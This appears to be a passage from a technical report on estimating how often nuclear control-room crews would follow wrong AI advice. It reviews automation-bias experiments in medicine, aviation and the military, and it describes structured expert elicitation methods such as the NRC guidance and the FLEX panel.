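Earlier nuclear experiments show that automation often helps, but not with every task. Watkins and colleagues' review of this work describes a 2009 study by Jou and colleagues in which automation reduced workload when operators shut down a reactor but not when they reset alarms. In 2021, Qing and colleagues found that more automated procedures reduced workload compared with paper ones but left operators less aware of the plant's condition. Using a simplified reactor simulation, Hall and colleagues (2023) found that more advanced computer-based procedures improved performance and sometimes reduced workload.

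A 2010 experiment by Skraaning, Eitrheim and Lau bears more directly on f. They compared a display that showed what the automation was doing with one that did not. Operators with the more transparent display trusted the automation more and understood the situation better, but they were worse at detecting disturbances in the plant. Watkins and colleagues suggest that the extra information may have overloaded the operators. Designers who hope to reduce f by explaining the AI's reasoning should test whether operators still look at the gauges.

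Abbas and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Hsieh and colleagues on a system that helped users identify the right procedure for an abnormal event in a nuclear plant. Among 32 graduate students, the system reduced both errors and decision time by 25%. This is evidence that advice can help in a nuclear task, but an overall error rate is not enough to estimate f or r.

### An experiment that would measure f

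A better experiment would use complete licensed crews, because a second operator or a supervisor may catch an error that the first operator accepts. In the NRC experiments, the other crew members were researchers following a script, so they could not provide a realistic check. A better experiment would also have crews use the advisory system in routine training for several months beforehand, because their reliance on the system depends on its track record.

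Each crew would then face three accident scenarios of similar difficulty: one without advice, one with correct advice and one with wrong advice. The researchers would rotate the scenarios between these conditions so an unusually hard one would not distort the comparison. Wrong advice should come last, so catching an error does not affect how a crew responds to the correct advice. Fatigue might then affect the wrong-advice results, so the session should be short.

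Before the experiment, independent specialists would decide which actions are correct in each scenario. The wrong recommendation should be one that the real software could plausibly make, such as stopping the injection pumps because a level gauge reads high. The other gauges would read correctly. A later experiment could add a faulty gauge that misleads both the software and the crew.

Crews should receive the instructions they would get at their plant, without a special warning that the session includes errors. The researchers should leave their questions until the end, because some participants in the chemical-plant study found questions during the run intrusive, and asking someone to explain a recommendation may prompt them to check it. Because crews from the same plant talk to each other, the researchers would need several versions of the wrong advice.

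For each scenario, the researchers would record what the system recommended, what the crew did and whether the crew reversed a mistake in time. Logs and eye-tracking could show whether anyone looked at the relevant gauges. With 21 crews, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Condition | Right action | Action that the wrong advice recommends | Another error, or too late |
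| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No advice | 17 | 2 | 2 |
| Correct advice | 19 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong advice | 12 | 7 | 2 |

Here f is 7/21, or 0.33. But two of the 21 crews took the same wrong action without advice, so the advice probably caused about five of the seven cases. If the experiment had not included a no-advice condition, the researchers would have attributed all seven to automation bias.

Measuring r is harder. A crew that takes the right action after correct advice may have followed the advice, or may have ignored it and reached the same conclusion independently. Interviews after the session could help separate the two, but a PSA can do without the distinction. The analyst needs only the failure rate with correct advice, 2/21, and the failure rate with wrong advice, 9/21 if no crew reverses its mistake in time. With w = 0.05:

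HEP with AI = 0.95 × 2/21 + 0.05 × 9/21 ≈ 0.11

The HEP without advice is 4/21, or 0.19, so the AI would help in these scenarios. This calculation also avoids the doubtful assumption that crews who reject advice perform as well as crews who never received any. With only 21 crews, each of the three failure rates would still be very uncertain.

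## Borrowing automation bias figures from other fields

Control-room experiments have not yet produced a value for wrong-advice acceptance, f, so an analyst may want to borrow one from medicine, aviation or the military, where researchers have long given people wrong automated advice and counted how many followed it. Medicine has the most controlled experiments. The older ones used software that is now obsolete, so their results for accurate advice are mainly of historical interest, but people's responses to wrong advice may have changed less.

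### Experiments with clinicians

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 US clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. They saw two cases without AI and six with AI predictions, three of which came from a deliberately biased model. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

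| Condition | Accuracy | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard AI | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard AI with explanation | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased AI | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased AI with explanation | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The explanations were heatmaps showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used. Some highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, which should have warned the clinicians. The heatmaps recovered only about two points of accuracy, a difference that could be due to chance.

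The 11.3-point fall may understate the effect of a wrong prediction, because a model biased about pneumonia could still be right about the other two diagnoses. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reports that the cases without AI always came first, so practice or fatigue could also have affected the comparison.

Electrocardiogram (ECG) machines often print a diagnosis, so they provide another test. Stein describes an experiment in which trainee doctors' accuracy fell from 57% to 48% when researchers deliberately made the computer's readings wrong. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), a wrong reading had no effect on how trainees interpreted the ECG, but 30% of those who saw it recommended a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of those who did not. The experiment used only one ECG, but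 its result is a good reason to record what a control-room crew does as well as what it says is wrong with the plant.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) has the most useful design for a PSA. In the study, 120 senior medical students prescribed lists of medicines on a simulated hospital system. Every list included one medicine that was dangerous for the patient. The system either gave no alerts, gave a correct alert about the dangerous medicine, or missed it and gave a false alert about a safe one. The students knew that alerts were occasionally wrong, and each alert had a link to a reliable drug reference.

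| Error, as a share of scenarios | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld a safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Because the experiment includes all three conditions, an analyst can calculate the break-even AI error probability, w, without assuming anything about students who reject advice. For dangerous medicines, the error rate with the system is 0.083(1 − w) + 0.778w, which equals the unaided rate of 0.491 when w is 0.59. The alerts could fail in more than half of scenarios and still prevent more of these errors than they caused. For safe medicines, which students rarely withheld without alerts, the break-even w is only 0.036.

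Lyell and colleagues also varied how complicated the scenarios were and interrupted some students partway through. Neither made a significant difference to automation bias.

The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found larger effects. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

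### What the figure of 6–11% measures

Reviews of clinical decision support often report that users change a right answer to a wrong one in 6–11% of cases. That percentage is of all cases, including those in which the advice was right, so it is not an estimate of f.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found a similar figure. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI. The experts replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one in about 7% of the 560 assessments.

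If people make this change only when the advice is wrong, its frequency is roughly:

share of advice that is wrong × share of those cases in which the person was right at first × f

Suppose people are initially right in 70% of the cases where the advice is wrong. If a third of the advice is wrong, a rate of 7% implies that f is 0.3. If only a tenth is wrong, the same rate implies that f is 1. If a control-room system is wrong on 1% of demands, the rate must stay below 1%, however readily operators accept its errors. An analyst who entered 0.07 as f would be using a number that depends mostly on how many errors the experimenters chose to include.

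The pathology experiment also shows that people can partly accept advice. In their final estimates, the experts gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own first estimate. An operator might similarly choose a flow rate between the recommended one and the one they had in mind. The event tree has only two branches for the operator's response, so the analyst has to decide how large an adjustment counts as acting on wrong advice.

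### Trials with language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

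Physicians who received only correct AI recommendations chose the right diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the group that also received incorrect ones. Half of the second group's recommendations were correct, so if these physicians did as well as the first group on those cases, they were right in about 62% of the cases with incorrect recommendations. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show how many of those mistakes the physicians would have made anyway.

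Display design can reduce the harm from automation bias. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, and they scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. The rating came from three other language models, so these physicians also got a second opinion. A plant that copied this design would need to know how often all the models make the same mistake.

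The closest figure to f comes from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology answered multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer, which cited medical sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. The physicians switched to a wrong answer in 17 of these (35%). Chanda and colleagues do not consider this automation bias in the sense of indiscriminate deference, because the physicians also kept many of their right answers. An f of 0.35 is still large enough to matter in a PSA, whatever its cause.

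The published counts also make it possible to check whether people and software find the same cases difficult:

| Model's answer | Decisions | Physicians wrong alone | Physicians wrong with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 644 | 27% | 10% |
| Wrong | 92 | 48% | 66% |

Physicians working alone were wrong almost twice as often on the questions that the model got wrong. Because the simple formula uses a single unaided HEP, h, it would have underestimated failures among people who rejected wrong advice.

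The citations made the biggest difference. Physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases (f = 0.65) when they judged that at least one citation supported the model's wrong answer, and in 2 of 25 (f = 0.08) when they saw no such support. The comparison was not randomised, and physicians who already found the answer convincing may have read the citations more generously. Still, such a wide range of f within one experiment is a reason not to apply the average to a different display.

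Trial results also differ on how much language models help overall. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning in one randomised trial. In a 2026 trial, AI advice improved diagnosis, but physicians working with the AI were not clearly better than the AI alone.

### A count from ordinary practice

Experiments do not show whether clinicians take more care with real patients. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, a study of primary care in one Swedish region, examined the records of 988 patients in whom ECG software had diagnosed one of these two heart rhythm disorders. The diagnosis was wrong for 89 patients, and physicians did not correct 36 of these errors. That gives an f of 0.40, with a 95% interval from about 0.31 to 0.51.

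Twelve of the 89 patients went on to receive blood thinners inappropriately. If failure means giving the wrong treatment, the figure is 12/89, or 0.13, which already allows for some errors being corrected before treatment.

This count includes the errors that people caught, which nuclear event reports leave out. However, the researchers had to rely on patient records for what the physicians had done, and the study covered only one software program.

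### Aviation, driving and the military

According to Stein, pilots in realistic cockpit simulators have followed wrong automated recommendations that contradicted both their instruments and their own earlier assessments. Research on levels of automation found that more automation improved flight performance and reduced workload, but that pilots paid less attention to their main instruments.

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) summarises flight-simulator research on how to reduce automation bias. Making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions helped, as did telling them about the bias and encouraging them to verify the system's output. Crews were as prone to the bias as individuals.

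Driving research is less useful for a PSA of advisory systems. *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes* (Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator study in which an automated car began following the vehicle ahead too closely, and the driver had to notice and take over. The 50 drivers in the analysis trusted automation less after experiencing these failures, and whether the car displayed a warning had the strongest effect on trust during the drives. The paper does not report how often drivers failed to take over. Also, the car stays in control unless the driver intervenes, which is closer to management by exception than to advice.

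Military accidents have been attributed to both too much trust in automation and too little. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 after the system had classified them as threats, killing three people. Stein cites an analysis that blamed both unwarranted trust in the classification and training that put too little emphasis on checking it. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected its output. As with nuclear event reports, neither case can supply a rate for these errors.

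Kahn and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point had seconds to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. The cadets then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries, who had taken the same test three years earlier.

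The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and the public in 9.0%, including trials in which the advice was right. In a statistical model limited to wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. Even these are probably too low to use as f, because the model appears to include participants whose first answer was wrong. There were only two possible answers, so these participants already agreed with the wrong advice and had nothing to change. In practice trials, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%. If each group was as accurate in the main test, about 11% of cadets and 35% of the public who were right at first switched to the wrong answer.

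Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the cadets' better results, though their design cannot prove it. They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure seems to include people who were already right and kept their answer, so it cannot be used for correct-advice rejection, r.

### Four ways to transfer one result

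Suppose an analyst wants to apply the result from Jabbour and colleagues to a control-room task with an unaided HEP of 0.001. The clinicians' error rate rose from 27.0% to 38.3%. An analyst can express this increase in at least four ways, each with a different answer for the HEP when the advice is wrong:

| What the analyst transfers | Value from the clinical study | HEP with wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
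| Ratio of error rates | 0.383 / 0.270 = 1.42 | 0.0014 |
| Ratio of odds | 0.621 / 0.370 = 1.68 | 0.0017 |
| Difference in error rates | 0.383 − 0.270 = 0.113 | 0.114 |
| Share of right answers lost | 0.113 / 0.730 = 0.155 | 0.156 |

The choice of scale determines whether the AI looks like a large benefit or a serious hazard, and the highest answer is about 110 times the lowest. With w = 0.05 and r = 0.1, using the ratio of error rates gives an overall HEP of about 0.0002, which means the AI would prevent five out of six failures. Using the share of right answers lost gives about 0.008, eight times the unaided HEP.

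The ratio of error rates from a difficult task cannot be large, so multiplying a small HEP by it can greatly understate automation bias. Analysts used to SPAR-H multipliers may still prefer a ratio, and meta-analyses report them. Rosbach and colleagues cite one in which wrong advice from clinical software made a wrong decision 26% more likely. With an unaided error rate of 27%, the ratio would be only 3.7 even if wrong advice misled every clinician. Multiplying an HEP of 0.001 by 3.7 gives 0.0037, but an operator who always followed wrong advice would fail every time.

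The share of right answers lost avoids this problem and matches the event tree. If P is the probability of failure with wrong advice, the model assumes that:

P = f + (1 − f)h, so f = (P − h) / (1 − h)

The prescribing experiment allows a rough test of which measure stays stable when the unaided error rate changes, because the same students made two kinds of error:

| Effect of incorrect alerts | Missed the dangerous medicine | Withheld a safe medicine |
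| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaided error rate | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Ratio of error rates | 1.6 | 8.7 |
| Ratio of odds | 3.6 | 23 |
| Difference in error rates | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Implied f | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Only f stays nearly the same. The agreement could be a coincidence, because this is a single experiment and missing a danger is a different kind of mistake from believing a false alert. The students rarely withheld safe medicines without alerts, yet they accepted most of the false alerts about them. These results don't support the reasonable argument that f should be lower on easy tasks, where wrong advice looks more obviously wrong.

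The same formula puts most of the other studies on a common scale:

| Study | People | Implied f |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kahn and colleagues | Military cadets | About 0.11 |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Hospital clinicians | 0.15 |
| ECG experiment described by Stein | Trainee doctors | 0.16 |
| Chanda and colleagues | Physicians in dermatology | 0.35 |
| Swedish ECG records | Primary care physicians | 0.40 |
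| Mammography experiment | Very experienced radiologists | 0.45 |
| Lyell and colleagues | Medical students | 0.56 to 0.61 |
| Mammography experiment | Inexperienced radiologists | 0.75 |

The mammography values may be slightly too high, because the accuracy used for comparison may come from readings with correct suggestions instead of unaided readings. The Swedish value is a direct count and could include errors the physicians would have made without the software.

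### How similar is a control room?

An analyst choosing from this list should compare each study with the task in the PSA. The table compares the feed-and-bleed decision with three of the studies on seven points.

| | Feed-and-bleed decision | Jabbour and colleagues | Swedish ECG records | Kahn and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Diagnose the plant and act | Diagnose a written case | Confirm or correct an ECG reading | Identify an aircraft |
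| Time available | Minutes | No clinical time pressure | Ordinary patient care | 7 or 10 seconds |
| Training | Licensed operators with simulator practice | Working clinicians | Working physicians | Cadets with five practice trials |
| Independent indications | Other gauges | X-ray, tests and examination | The ECG trace | Visible features of the aircraft |
| Teamwork | A crew | One person | Usually one physician | One person |
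| Frequency of AI error | Probably low | Half the AI cases used a biased model | 9% of these diagnoses | Half the recommendations |
| Consequences | Real | None | Real | None |

No study matches on every point. The Swedish records are closest on consequences and frequency of error, but the physicians were not working in a crew or responding to an emergency.

The task probably makes f lower in a control room. Unlike a doctor reading a mammogram, nuclear crews have written procedures for most emergencies, and advice that contradicts the current step should attract attention. This protection disappears if the plant tells crews to let the AI choose the procedure.

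Independent indications should also lower f if they are easy to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. But the medical students had a drug reference one click away and still accepted most false alerts, so an analyst cannot assume a crew will look at a gauge just because it is on the same panel. If the gauge has the same fault that misled the software, looking at it will raise f.

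The effect of time pressure is harder to predict. In the study by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists under time pressure did not abandon right answers more often, but they relied on the AI more and made larger errors. Of two earlier studies the paper cites, one found that time pressure increased reliance on automation and the other found that it reduced it. No established result supports raising f for a short time window, so an analyst who does so is making a cautious assumption.

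Expertise usually lowers f, as the mammography results show. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* also measured how far AI misled people about ear infections, with values above 1 meaning that the AI pulled them towards the wrong diagnosis. The value was 1.4 among medical students and 0.9 among clinicians with at least 11 years of experience. Licensed operators should therefore do better than students. But the very experienced radiologists still had an f of about 0.45, so experience alone does not justify a value near zero.

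Until someone tests nuclear crews, it is safer to use the same f for a crew as for one person. HRA often allows for a second person catching an error, and if two operators each had an f of 0.3 and judged the advice independently, both would accept it only 9% of the time. The flight-simulator research does not support such a reduction. Stein also cites evidence that teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that automation had failed to flag.

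The strongest reason to expect a higher f in a control room is that AI errors are infrequent. Kahn and colleagues quote a systematic review that found people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. In many experiments, a third to a half of the advice is wrong, so participants may become suspicious. The mammography experiment began with ten correct suggestions, which may be one reason for its large effect.

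Real consequences probably lower f, because people who feel personally accountable rely less on automation. Stein notes that having to comply with a procedure did not give the same protection. The Swedish physicians still left 40% of the software's errors uncorrected, even though the patients were real.

### Whether to borrow at all

PSAs already borrow human data from outside nuclear power, through sources such as THERP and IDHEAS-DATA. An analyst who declines to borrow a value for f and leaves AI advice out of the model has in effect set f to zero. The studies above give good reason to reject that value, because trained people in several fields, using very different software, followed wrong advice at rates well above 1%.

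The case against borrowing is that none of the studies measured the combination that matters: an experienced crew, an emergency procedure, working gauges and a system that is almost never wrong. Some of these features should lower f and others should raise it, but nobody knows by how much, so an analyst cannot correct a clinical figure for the differences. Researchers also choose wrong advice they expect to be tempting, while real software may make errors that are easier or harder to spot. A borrowed number can also seem more authoritative as analysts copy it from one document to the next, and a reader who sees "f = 0.15" in a PSA may not realise that it came from doctors reading written cases about pneumonia.

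These objections rule out borrowing a single value, but they are weaker against a range. If f varies from 0.1 to 0.75, which covers all the values in the list, and h = 0.01 and r = 0.1 stay fixed, the break-even w is 8.3% at the lowest f and 1.2% at the highest. Within the limits of the simple formula, a system wrong on fewer than 1.2% of demands would help crews at any f in the range, and one wrong on more than 8.3% would do harm at any f in the range. For a system in between, whether it helps depends on how the particular crew would respond to the particular software, and an analyst without measurements has to ask people who know both.

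## How a structured expert elicitation is run

An analyst who has no measurement of wrong-advice acceptance, f, for a particular crew and system can use structured expert elicitation to estimate it. The organisers decide in advance what to ask, whom to ask and what evidence the experts should read, and they record each expert's estimate, uncertainty and reasons. The method is well established in nuclear safety, where regulators have used it to estimate the frequency of pipe breaks, the course of severe accidents and human error probabilities (HEPs).

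### When elicitation is justified

The main American guide for nuclear work is the NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (NUREG-2255, November 2024). It gives three conditions for an elicitation: a decision to make or a model to complete, sparse or uncertain information, and a benefit worth the time and money. Even then, the NRC prefers data to judgement where collecting data is possible, and it warns against choosing elicitation only to save money.

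For f, the first two conditions clearly hold. The third depends on the alternatives. A plant that can put about 20 licensed crews through a simulator experiment should do so, because that would measure f. Elicitation is easier to defend when a plant must decide whether to buy the system before any crew has trained on it. It can also cover situations that an experiment leaves out, such as a faulty gauge that gives both the software and the crew a wrong reading.

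The NRC adds that elicitation may be a poor choice when there are too few experts to represent the technical community. This is a serious obstacle to using elicitation for AI advice in control rooms, since hardly anyone has worked with it.

### Ten steps in four phases

The aim is to represent the "center, body, and range" of the technical community's views. Roughly, the center is the middle estimate, the body is the spread of views most informed people would find reasonable, and the range extends to the extremes someone could still defend. The experts don't have to agree. If three of them expect 5% of crews to follow wrong advice and three expect 50%, the result should include both views, because a compromise of 25% might be a figure none of them believes.

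The NRC quotes a warning that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. For example, if five out of six experts put f below 0.1, that does not make it 83% likely that f is below 0.1.

| Phase | Steps |
| --- | --- |
| Planning and preparation | 1. Define the elicitation. 2. Form the expert panel. 3. Write the project plan. |
| Pre-elicitation work | 4. Assemble the data and send them to the experts. 5. Agree on what the questions mean. 6. Train the experts and pilot the procedure. |
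| Elicitation | 7. Obtain each expert's judgement. 8. Combine the judgements. |
| Final documentation | 9. Document the process and results, and have the sponsor's staff review them. |
| All four phases | 10. Peer review from start to finish. |

Everyone on the panel has a defined role. Proponent experts make the estimates and defend them. Resource experts explain data or equipment but make no estimates. Technical integrators lead the discussion, challenge the proponents and combine their judgements. Peer reviewers attend from the beginning so that they can point out mistakes in time to correct them. The NRC's table of options lists four to six proponents, and workshops in its pilot projects were hard to manage with more than six or seven.

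Steps 7 and 8 take three workshops. At the first, the panel examines the data and nobody gives an estimate. At the second, the proponents present their estimates, question each other and revise if they wish. At the third, they examine the combined result. The NRC advises against sessions longer than three days, because tired experts talk to each other less and think less carefully.

Experts should have some training in cognitive biases before they receive the data, since people tend to stay close to the first number they see. At the first workshop, the panel should also discuss how long its judgements will remain valid and what changes would require new ones. This may be the most useful thing the panel writes down if the developer updates the AI software every few months.

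### SSHAC, Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

The NRC adapted its procedure from one that the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) published in 1997 for estimating earthquake hazard at nuclear sites, where the data were uncertain and specialists could interpret them with different models. The NRC kept the committee's aim, expert roles, workshops and peer review. The SSHAC method has four fixed levels of effort, with more people and meetings at each higher level. The NRC's general procedure instead lets the organisers choose the size of the panel and the number of meetings to suit the difficulty and safety significance of the problem. None of the NRC's three pilot projects had matched a SSHAC level exactly. For problems in which experts must build or compare models of a complex physical process, the NRC still refers analysts to the SSHAC documents.

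Three other procedures are common outside nuclear power: Delphi (the oldest), IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), and SHELF (the Sheffield Elicitation Framework). They differ mainly in when the experts discuss the question and when they revise their estimates.

| Procedure | When experts talk | When they revise | Final result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delphi | Usually never; a coordinator circulates anonymous answers and reasons | Privately, after each round | A summary of the last round, often the median |
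| IDEA | After private first estimates | Privately, once, after the discussion | An average of the second estimates |
| SHELF | After private first estimates | Together | One distribution that the group agrees an impartial observer would accept |
| NRC | About the data before estimating, then about each other's estimates | Individually, during and after the second workshop | A distribution that the integrators build from the individual estimates |

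Open discussion exposes misunderstandings that anonymous rounds can miss. If one expert imagines a crew with five minutes to act and another imagines an hour, they will find out when they explain their numbers. But discussion also gives confident or senior people more influence. The NRC tries to limit this by having experts take turns presenting their judgements.

For f, it makes sense to borrow the private first estimate from IDEA and SHELF. A panel would probably include experienced operators and academic researchers, and the researchers might defer to someone who has run a reactor. If each person has written down a number before the discussion, the integrators can at least see who changed theirs and ask why.

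### HEPs for portable emergency equipment

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the NRC ordered American utilities to prepare their nuclear plants for a long loss of electrical power. The utilities bought portable pumps and diesel generators as part of a strategy called FLEX, and many then wanted to credit this equipment in their PSAs. But the usual methods had no suitable HEPs for jobs such as towing a generator into place and connecting it, and SPAR-H gave such actions no credit.

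*Applying HRA to FLEX* (Xing, Kichline et al., 2020) describes how the NRC asked experts for these HEPs in 2018. The NRC considered collecting data from training sessions, but this would have taken too long because plants held FLEX training only every few years. The situation resembles that of AI advice because the equipment was new and nobody had used it in a real accident.

The panel had six members, three from the NRC and three from industry. One was a senior reactor operator who maintained the emergency procedures at Three Mile Island, and another had been on site for 50 NRC audits of the new strategies. Most of the others had a background in risk analysis or reactor operation. The panel held five teleconferences and one in-person workshop.

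Each expert estimated HEPs for five actions in two scenarios, one with no damage from outside the plant and one with a flood. They gave the 1st, 50th and 99th percentiles of each HEP and their reasons. They assumed the crew had enough time, because IDHEAS calculates the probability of running out of time separately. This table lists some of the averages, with the averaged 1st and 99th percentiles in brackets.

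| Task | No external damage | Flood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transport the generator | 0.057 (0.023–0.27) | 0.14 (0.038–0.52) |
| Connect and start the generator | 0.088 (0.027–0.31) | 0.16 (0.043–0.41) |
| Refill the water tank | 0.046 (0.01–0.28) | 0.14 (0.072–0.36) |
| Declare an extended loss of power | 0.31 (0.046–0.66) | 0.19 (0.089–0.35) |
| Switch off electrical loads to save the batteries | 0.063 (0.011–0.22) | 0.08 (0.025–0.31) |

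These HEPs are about ten times as high as most HEPs for well-practised control-room actions. The experts blamed infrequent training and unfamiliar scenarios, and some doubted that plants would maintain the equipment well over the years.

The experts' reasons were often as informative as their numbers. Declaring an extended loss of power was the only one of these tasks that the panel considered more likely to fail without a flood. The declaration commits the crew to disconnecting equipment they may still want to use, and one expert pointed out that they will hesitate if the plant looks undamaged and power might soon return. An analyst who multiplied adverse factors would have expected the flood to make every task harder.

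As a check, Xing and colleagues asked the panel for the probability that the whole strategy would fail. The average answer was 0.51, close to the 0.55 that the project team calculated from the individual actions. The agreement may be weaker than it looks, because if the errors are independent, the published averages for declaring the loss of power, switching off loads and using both the generator and the pump combine to about 0.61 without external damage and 0.69 in the flood.

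### What went wrong

The experts sometimes made different assumptions about the same action. Xing and colleagues report that estimates for the same action varied by up to a factor of ten, but for the decision to use the portable generator, the experts' middle estimates ran from 0.001 to 0.17, a factor of 170. The expert with the highest estimate assumed a hurried setup. The expert with the lowest started from SPAR-H and allowed for the extra time that a working generator would provide. Two of the six experts used SPAR-H as a reference, even though the NRC had convened the panel because existing methods didn't cover these actions.

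The panel spent much of the workshop's first day agreeing on the details of the scenarios. Even then, some members pictured the portable equipment under shelter and others pictured it outdoors. The project team concluded that it should have held a separate in-person meeting to develop the scenarios.

The worksheet also described the percentiles in a confusing way, calling the 1st the best case, the 99th the worst and the 50th "the most likely case". An expert could take the best and worst cases to mean a well-prepared plant and a badly prepared one, but the percentiles should express the expert's uncertainty about one HEP in one defined situation, not variation between plants. The most likely value also differs from the 50th percentile when a distribution is skewed, as most of these were. The integrators nevertheless averaged the 50th percentiles and reported the result as the mean HEP.

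Xing and colleagues acknowledge a "fundamental flaw" in their elicitation. They never asked how each expert's probability was distributed between the three percentiles, because the experts felt they had too little experience to say. Without those distributions, nobody could properly combine the experts' uncertainties, which a PSA needs as well as the middle value.

Several other problems came from saving time. A two-hour teleconference replaced the workshop on the data, and the integrators did not make the experts state which data they had used. The team did not run a full pilot, so nobody discovered that the schedule was too tight, and the team had to drop several performance-shaping factors (PSFs) on the last day. The peer reviewers commented throughout but did not write a final report.

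The estimates also soon became outdated. Some experts said in 2018 that they would cut their HEPs to about a tenth if plants made FLEX part of their formal training programme. A 2019 follow-up project used the new IDHEAS-ECA method, included visits to two plants and developed more detailed scenarios. Plants had improved their FLEX programmes by then, and the follow-up results reflected more reliable operator actions.

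### A smaller elicitation for IDHEAS-ECA

An elicitation doesn't have to produce numbers. Coles, Baweja and Jefferson (2024), in *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application*, describe an online workshop from July 2022 on how analysts using IDHEAS-ECA should estimate the time an operator needs for a task and the time available. Six experts, four from the NRC and two from industry, discussed three broad questions in two and a half hours.

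The organisers sent the questions in advance and contacted each expert to clear up any confusion. At the workshop, the experts had about four minutes to answer each question, and observers could speak only at set times. Afterwards, the experts checked a written record of their answers, and none of their corrections changed the conclusions. Two prominent experts answered by email instead, partly because they were hard to schedule and partly because their presence might have swayed the others.

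Coles and colleagues had no budget for a pilot, peer review or training beyond a short introduction. Their experience shows that a few simple rules can keep a short meeting orderly. Nobody gave probabilities, however, so it doesn't show that a short meeting produces good ones.

The format would suit the early stages of an elicitation on AI advice. Before anyone estimates f, the organisers could hold a similar meeting to ask operators which wrong recommendations would be tempting, which gauges they would look at and what would make them suspicious. They could then base the numerical questions on situations operators recognise. Doing this would have saved the FLEX panel much of its first day.

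### Turning f into a question

If an analyst asks a panel, "What effect will AI advice have on operator error?", experts could give very different answers simply because they have different tasks in mind. In an earlier example, the same AI multiplied the error probability by 15 on an easy task and by 0.28 on a hard one. Two experts thinking of those two tasks could therefore seem to disagree by a factor of more than 50, even if they agree on how reliable the AI is and how crews respond to it.

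A useful question fixes the conditions instead. The details here are invented, but they continue the feed-and-bleed example.

| Condition | What the experts assume |
| --- | --- |
| AI version | Version 4.1, with the display that the plant will install; wrong on about 1% of demands in tests |
| Crew | A complete licensed crew that has trained with the system for a year |
| Task | Keep feed and bleed going after a loss of all feedwater |
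| Wrong advice | "Stop the injection pumps", because one level gauge reads high |
| Contrary indications | Correct temperature and pressure gauges on the same panel, which show that the reactor still needs water |
| Time available | Five minutes to accept or reject the advice |
| What counts as following | The crew stops the pumps because of the advice, even if it restarts them later |

The question is then: "All of these crews receive the wrong advice. Of 1,000 such crews, how many would follow the advice?"

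A panel for an earlier version of IDHEAS shows why the opening sentence is needed. The NRC reports that the organisers asked how likely a condition, once it had occurred, was to lead to an error, but several experts instead estimated how often the condition would occur. The organisers explained the difference repeatedly, yet one expert still misunderstood, and the lead integrator had to leave out that expert's estimates.

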